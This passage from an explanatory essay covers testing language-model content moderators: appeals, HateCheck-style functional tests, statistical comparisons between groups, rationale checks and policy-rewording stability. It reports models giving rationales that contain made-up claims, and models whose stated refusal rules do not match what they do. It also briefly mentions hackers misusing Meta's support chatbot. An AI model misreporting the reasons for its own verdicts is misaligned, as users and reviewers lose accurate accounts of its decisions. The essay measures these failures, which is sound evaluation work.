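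The complaint in this example was about what readers saw, not about a removed comment, so it doesn't show a moderation error. But a similar mistranslation could cause one if a reviewer or a model judged a post from its translation. Even a reviewer who applied the policy perfectly could reach the wrong verdict, because they wouldn't be reading what the user wrote. If a translation of the bus post dropped the words "told my mum to", the author would seem to be attacking an immigrant.

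These errors are hard to find afterwards because the rationale would match the translated text, so a reviewer who couldn't read the original would see nothing wrong. To catch them, a platform would need to keep the original next to the translation and have people who know the language read some appeals. Meta's models may avoid some of these mistakes if they read posts in the original language, but they could still confuse similar words.

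### Appeals, and what a second automated reading misses

Well-known accounts often get help quickly, while ordinary users depend on the appeals process. The No Kings and Nixon accounts were back online within about two hours. In Brazil, the promise of human review within two hours covered only the advertising accounts of presidential campaigns.

Constantin describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later an automated process rejected the appeal. The reply read, "You cannot request another review of this decision." More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals.

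Her ban was one of the five that Meta attributed to its older tools, so it isn't evidence against the language models. It does raise the question of whether a person will read every appeal against a disabled account. In its March post, Meta said people would "continue to play a key role" in decisions such as these appeals, but that could mean only that people design and check the system that handles them.

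An automated appeal can fail because it repeats the first decision. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts and every author appeals. If human reviewers who haven't seen the first decision judge 80% of the posts correctly, 800 are restored. If the same model reviews the posts again and repeats its decision 95% of the time, only 50 are. A different model might do better, unless both were trained on the same past decisions.

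The information needed to judge a case may also lie outside the post. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta then banned them over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, reviewing it again would only have confirmed the ban. Meta needed to find out who controlled the accounts. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the New York Times intervened.

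A model could take such facts into account if the platform gave it the login history and the user's statement. Meta said in March that its new systems had detected an account takeover by considering a new location, a changed password and profile edits together. An appeals system with the same information might have helped Rodney. But automated help also carries risks. In May, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

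Instagram gave Nixon 180 days to appeal, until April 25, 2027. Her page would be useful to her campaign for only seven of those days, so a correct decision in December would have come too late to help.

Appeals also affect how a platform measures its mistakes. In the invented example, authors win 80% of their appeals when people decide them and 5% when the model does, although all 1,000 removals were wrong in both cases. A company that took a low rate of successful appeals as a sign of accuracy would think its moderation had improved.

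## How to test a moderation model for these failures

Successful appeals are a poor guide to a model's mistakes, so a platform also has to test the model on posts whose correct verdict is already known. It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests, because a model that fails them may not be worth testing further.

### Functional tests

A functional test is a small set of short texts that probe one ability, such as telling a quoted insult from a real one. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, brought this method from software engineering to hate speech detection. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, some of whom complained that systems flagged users for quoting abuse to call it out. From a first list of 59 abilities, the researchers kept 29 that they could test with clear right answers. Eighteen of the tests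 use hateful texts. The other 11 use harmless texts, each written as a close contrast to a hateful one. These are some of Perspective API's results from December 2020:

| Hateful texts, with an example | Correct | Harmless contrast, with an example | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising: "[Group] are scum" | 98.6% | Quoted to condemn it: "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 15.6% |
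| Negated praise: "[Group] lives do not matter" | 96.4% | Negated hate: "No [group] deserves to die" | 3.8% |
| Slur used as an insult | 66.0% | Reclaimed slur | 28.4% |
| Hate with swearing | 100% | Swearing without hate | 98.0% |

Perspective handled swearing well but mostly failed to account for quotation or negation, a weakness that can't be seen in its overall accuracy of 76.6%. Another commercial tool, SiftNinja, classified 86.6% of the harmless texts correctly but only 9.0% of the hateful ones, because it permitted nearly everything. A platform should therefore never run the harmless tests without the hateful ones.

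Röttger and colleagues wrote most of their texts as templates and filled in the names of seven groups, which produces stiff sentences. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write more natural texts for 24 of the abilities. A second model filtered out texts that didn't fit their test, leaving 4,731 of 5,874. HateBERT, an older classifier, did worse on the new texts in 10 of the 13 hateful tests, often because GPT-3.5 had expressed hatred without using slurs. The original handwritten texts were harder in seven of the 11 harmless tests, so they may still be better for finding false positives.

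People also need to check any test examples a model writes. GPT-3.5's examples of reclaimed slurs included "I love being a proud trans individual!", which contains no slur. A text calling for the eradication of all heterosexuals ended up among the harmless examples because it was classed as abuse of a group that isn't protected.

Current models do much better on HateCheck than Perspective did. The weakest of the four that Wang and Song tested averaged 95.3% across hateful and harmless texts, so it misjudged at most about 110 of the 1,165 harmless ones. Even if all those errors fell on the 314 harmless texts that quote or mention hatred to condemn it, the model still got about two thirds of the 314 right.

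Small models that a platform could run cheaply on its own computers may fail badly. Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which permitted only 3% to 34% of the texts that quote hate speech to denounce it, depending on how the prompt defined hate speech.

### What a pass is worth

A model that fails a functional test has a weakness, but as Röttger and colleagues point out, one that passes may still show that weakness on other sentences. Their test, HateCheck, leaves out humour because people disagree about which jokes are hateful, so a perfect score isn't evidence that a model can handle satire. HateCheck also has no threads or images.

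HateCheck's texts have also been public for years, so a model may have seen them in training. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested three models on HateCheck and could rule this out only for Flan-T5. A model that has memorised the answers might pass the test but fail on new sentences of the same kind.

The labels may not match a platform's rules either. HateCheck counts "Death to all capitalists" as harmless because capitalists aren't a protected group, but a platform that bans all calls for violence would want the model to flag it. Such mismatches may explain some apparent errors. Wang and Song's four models all failed on the same texts 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. These shared errors clustered around abuse of individuals, where the models applied a broader definition of hate speech than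 HateCheck's.

Versions in other languages also have gaps. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) also left them out of the Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese tests in *SEAHateCheck*, but they adapted the list of protected groups to each country. They found that models struggled most with local slang.

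For these reasons, a platform should write its own tests from its policy, with at least one pair of texts for every exception. For the exception that protects the bus post, one text would tell a stranger to go back where they came from and the other would report that someone said it. Fifty pairs with different insults, speakers and sentence structures would make a useful first test.

### Who decides the right answer

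Functional tests can have one right answer per text because researchers discard the doubtful cases. Five people judged each HateCheck text. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the text and everything else made from the same template. Ng and colleagues required three native speakers to agree unanimously. This rule and checks for unnatural wording removed about 17% of their texts.

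A test on real posts can't have one agreed answer for every post unless it leaves out the posts that moderators find hardest. Keeping contested posts and forcing one answer on each loses information. Jin and colleagues, for example, had three people rate each text from 1 to 5 and called it hateful if the average was above 3. Ratings of 3, 3 and 4 and ratings of 1, 4 and 5 both count as hateful under that rule, although in the second case one person saw no hate at all.

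Majority votes can also repeat the mistakes of annotators who don't know a dialect. At least some annotators should know the dialect or belong to the group a post concerns. All annotators also need the same information as the model, such as the thread and whatever the platform reveals about the author. The comparison in *Policy Over Purpose* was weaker because annotators had to assume who was speaking and most of the models did not.

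The simplest way to preserve disagreement among annotators is to store every vote, along with the relevant background of the person who cast it. The platform can then calculate error rates separately for unanimous and contested posts. Mistakes on unanimous posts are strong evidence against the model. On contested posts, the error rate is less informative than a comparison between the share of posts the model flags and the share a typical annotator flags. If annotators flag 40% of these posts on average and the model flags 80%, the model is probably too strict, even though nobody can say which of its verdicts are wrong.

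The platform still has to decide what happens to a contested post. Someone responsible for the policy can make that decision, but the platform should record it alongside the votes rather than replace them.

### How many posts a comparison needs

Once the labels exist, the platform can compare false positive rates between groups. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of one group's permitted posts, and the platform wants to notice if the rate for another group is 15%. The number of permitted posts it needs from each group is roughly

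n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that if there is no gap, the test will report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. Here the formula gives

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 = 682

A slightly more exact calculation gives 686, so about 690 posts per group is a sensible target. Smaller gaps need far more posts. To detect a rise from 10% to 12%, the platform would need about 3,840 per group.

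Collecting enough posts from a small group can take a lot of work. If the group writes 2% of all posts, a random sample would need about 35,000 posts to include 690 of theirs. Tests that use dialect pairs or substitute group names need fewer texts because they compare each text with an altered version of itself, but they don't measure error rates on real posts.

Testers should report the gap in flag rates with a confidence interval, a range of gaps that fit the data. If the model flags 69 of 690 posts from one group and 104 of 690 from the other, the gap is 5.1 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 8.6. If it flags 10 of 100 posts from one group and 15 of 100 from the other, the gap is about the same, but the interval runs from −4 to 14. A platform could accurately report "no significant difference" on the smaller sample even if the model were flagging one group's posts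 more than twice as often.

The formula assumes that posts are independent, which isn't true of posts built from the same template. If a model misreads a sentence structure, it may get all seven versions wrong. Wang and Song allowed for this by drawing random samples of whole templates 2,000 times and measuring how much the result varied. One of their models, Hy4, gave different verdicts for different groups on 10.5% of the hateful templates, with an interval from 7.4% to 13.8%.

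Comparing many groups can produce false positives. Seven groups make 21 pairs, so at the 5% significance level a perfectly fair model would show about one significant gap by chance. The platform should decide in advance which comparisons matter most, then retest any surprising result on new posts.

### Three checks on a rationale

Suppose a model flags the bus post with this rationale: "Breaks the rule 'Do not attack people for their national origin'. The author tells a woman to 'go back where you came from' and threatens another passenger."

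The easiest check is whether the rule the model quotes appears in the policy. A program can do this for every verdict if the prompt tells the model to copy the rule word for word. A failed match proves that the model misquoted or invented the rule, but a rationale that misapplies a real rule will still pass.

To test whether a model picked the right rule, annotators have to label the rule as well as the verdict. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, score the two separately. One of their data sets has 41 categories from Facebook's hate speech policy, and a system gets full credit for a violating post only if it chooses the same category as the annotators. They tested systems that select an answer without writing text, but the scoring would also work for a generative model. They dropped 175 sentences that fell under more than one category, but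 a platform would do better to keep such posts and accept any rule that applies.

The next check compares each factual claim with the post. A person splits the rationale into separate claims and marks each one as supported, contradicted or missing from the post:

- The post contains the words "go back where you came from": supported.
- The author says them to a woman: contradicted, because a man on the bus says them and the author reports it.
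- The author threatens another passenger: missing.

Checking a model's rationales against the post is the most direct test for fabricated reasons. The test should cover a random sample of rationales, including those for correct verdicts. It also needs a "can't tell" category for claims that the post neither supports nor contradicts, such as some claims about motives or outside events.

Another model could check the claims first. The model that filtered the GPT-HateCheck texts judges whether one text implies another, which is close to what this check requires. But an expert who read a sample of those texts thought that 83% fitted their tests before filtering and 89% afterwards, so the filter missed many errors. People would still have to check at least a sample of the claims that the second model approved.

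The last check tests whether the stated reason drove the verdict. The tester removes the cited passage, as for the comprehensiveness score, but checks whether the verdict changes rather than whether its probability falls. In the bus post, the tester could replace the insult with "something horrible", which keeps the sentence grammatical. If the model then permits the post, the insult probably triggered the flag, and the rationale is right about that even though it is wrong about who said the insult.

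To allow for chance, the tester should also run the original post again and test a version that omits a different passage of about the same length. If removing the cited passage changes verdicts far more often than either of these checks does, the rationales tend to name words that affect the verdict.

If the verdict stays the same after the tester removes the cited passage, the passage wasn't necessary, but the rationale may still give a real reason for the verdict. For example, a post with two separate threats breaks the rules even without one of them. If the verdict changes, the model may have reacted to the passage for a reason other than the one it gave. Removing text also can't test a rationale that cites something absent, such as "the author gives no sign of quoting". In that case, the tester could add a clear sign of quotation and see whether the verdict changes.

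Comparing a model's rationales for nearly identical texts can also show that its stated criteria differ between groups. Wang and Song's models, for example, treated hatred of women as a personal matter. Such a comparison does not show that the stated criteria caused the verdicts.

Asking a model which rules it follows is quicker than running these tests but much less reliable. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, had four models describe their rules for refusing 45 categories of harmful request, then sent them such requests. The most consistent model, o4-mini, followed its stated rules 80% of the time but gave no rule clear enough to test for 29% of the categories. Llama 3.3 stated a rule for every category but followed its rules only about 25% of the time. Refusing requests is a different task from judging posts, but a platform shouldn't assume that models describe their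 moderation behaviour any more accurately.

### Rewording the policy

A model's verdict should depend on what the policy means, not on how its sentences are arranged. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this on models that judged whether AI agents acted safely. That task is similar in form to moderating posts, because the model reads a written policy and a record of what happened, then gives a verdict.

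The researchers reworded a safety policy in three ways that should not change any verdict. They rearranged sentences, replaced words with equivalents ("must not" with "is prohibited from") or moved the exceptions into a section at the front. Three people had to agree that a rewrite kept the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default decision and level of risk. The main measure is

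excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after the rewrite − share that change when the same prompt runs again

The second term matters because models vary even at a temperature of 0, the setting that should make their answers most repeatable. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, changed about 14.1% of its verdicts when the exceptions moved, but 5.0% changed when nothing did, so the excess was 9.1 points. These are the results for all five models:

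| Model | Sentences rearranged | Words replaced | Exceptions moved | Ordinary variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 6.3 |

The paper gives 9.1% as its highest figure, although Gemini's 10.4% is higher. Gemini's results are less certain because many of its answers were malformed. Moving the exceptions caused the most trouble for Claude and DeepSeek. This is worrying for moderation because satire, quotation and reclaimed slurs often depend on exceptions.

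GPT-5.6, the only frontier model in the test, passed. Across the three kinds of rewrite, its excess was −0.8 points, meaning that its verdicts changed slightly less often after a rewrite than when it was given the same policy again. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", mainly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases after rewrites that kept the policy's meaning. This seems too harsh. Their main sample was half clear cases and half ambiguous ones, and three of the five rewrites they counted kept the meaning, so about 30% of random changes would fall into that category. A better criticism is that 6.3% of its verdicts varied when nothing had changed.

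A model could also pass by ignoring the policy. To rule this out, Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one and checked that verdicts changed from unsafe to safe. 59% of GPT-5.6's verdicts did, and none changed the other way. Across all five models, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all in the expected direction. Their figures show much larger reactions to real policy changes than to cosmetic ones, although they conclude that models react to both with "comparable strength".

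These results may not transfer to a platform's policy. Under a second safety policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the most stable of the four smaller models to the least. The tested policies were also fairly simple. A rulebook with hundreds of clauses would give a model more chances to miss an exception, and people would need much longer to certify each rewrite.

Dragomir's thesis shows why a platform should track both false positives and false negatives when it changes the wording of its prompt. Across seven definitions of hate speech, Llama's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%, but its false positive rate ranged from 32% to 47%. A definition based on Croatian criminal law gave Llama its highest false positive rate and another small model, Qwen 2.5, its lowest. The labels stayed the same even though the definitions differed in meaning, so some of these "errors" may have been correct under the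 definition in the prompt. Even so, a platform can't assume that a stricter-sounding policy will affect every model in the same way.

### A filled-in report

Weng and colleagues propose that developers publish a "Judge Card" with a model's stability results, its settings and the date of the test. A moderation report could use the same format with more rows. Here is an example card for an invented Model K, with 95% intervals in brackets. Five people labelled each real post, and the majority decided whether the policy permitted it.

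| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Set-up | One fixed version of Model K and of the policy; temperature 0; threads included |
| Quoted attacks wrongly flagged | 12 of 150, 8% (5% to 13%) |
| Negated hate wrongly flagged | 3 of 150, 2% (1% to 6%) |
| Direct attacks missed | 6 of 150, 4% (2% to 8%) |
| Permitted posts about Christians flagged | 69 of 690, 10.0% |
| Permitted posts about Muslims flagged | 104 of 690, 15.1% |
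| Gap between the two | 5.1 points (1.6 to 8.6) |
| Same gap, posts that all five annotators would permit | 30 of 600 against 60 of 600, 5.0 points (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Contested posts flagged, both groups | 83 of 180, 46% |
| Rationales that quote a rule not in the policy | 8 of 400, 2% (1% to 4%) |
| Rationales with a claim the post contradicts or lacks | 36 of 400, 9% (7% to 12%) |
| Verdict changes when the cited passage goes | 130 of 200 flagged posts, 65% |
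| Verdict changes when another passage goes | 24 of 200, 12% |
| Verdict changes when the policy's exceptions move | 70 of 1,000, against 30 on an identical rerun; excess 4.0 points (2.1 to 5.9) |

Model K handles negation well and usually cites words that affect its verdict. The gap between the two religious groups is more serious. Annotator disagreement can't explain the gap, which is just as large on posts that all five annotators would permit. The two sets of posts may still differ in subject, so the team should next test the model on the same sentences with the names of the religions swapped.

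The rationales aren't ready for users either, since about 900 in every 10,000 would contain a claim that the post didn't support. Model K could reasonably sort posts for human reviewers while the team works on these faults, as long as the reviewers judge each post before they read its rationale. The team would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model or someone rearranges the policy, since just moving the exceptions changed more verdicts than ordinary variation would explain.
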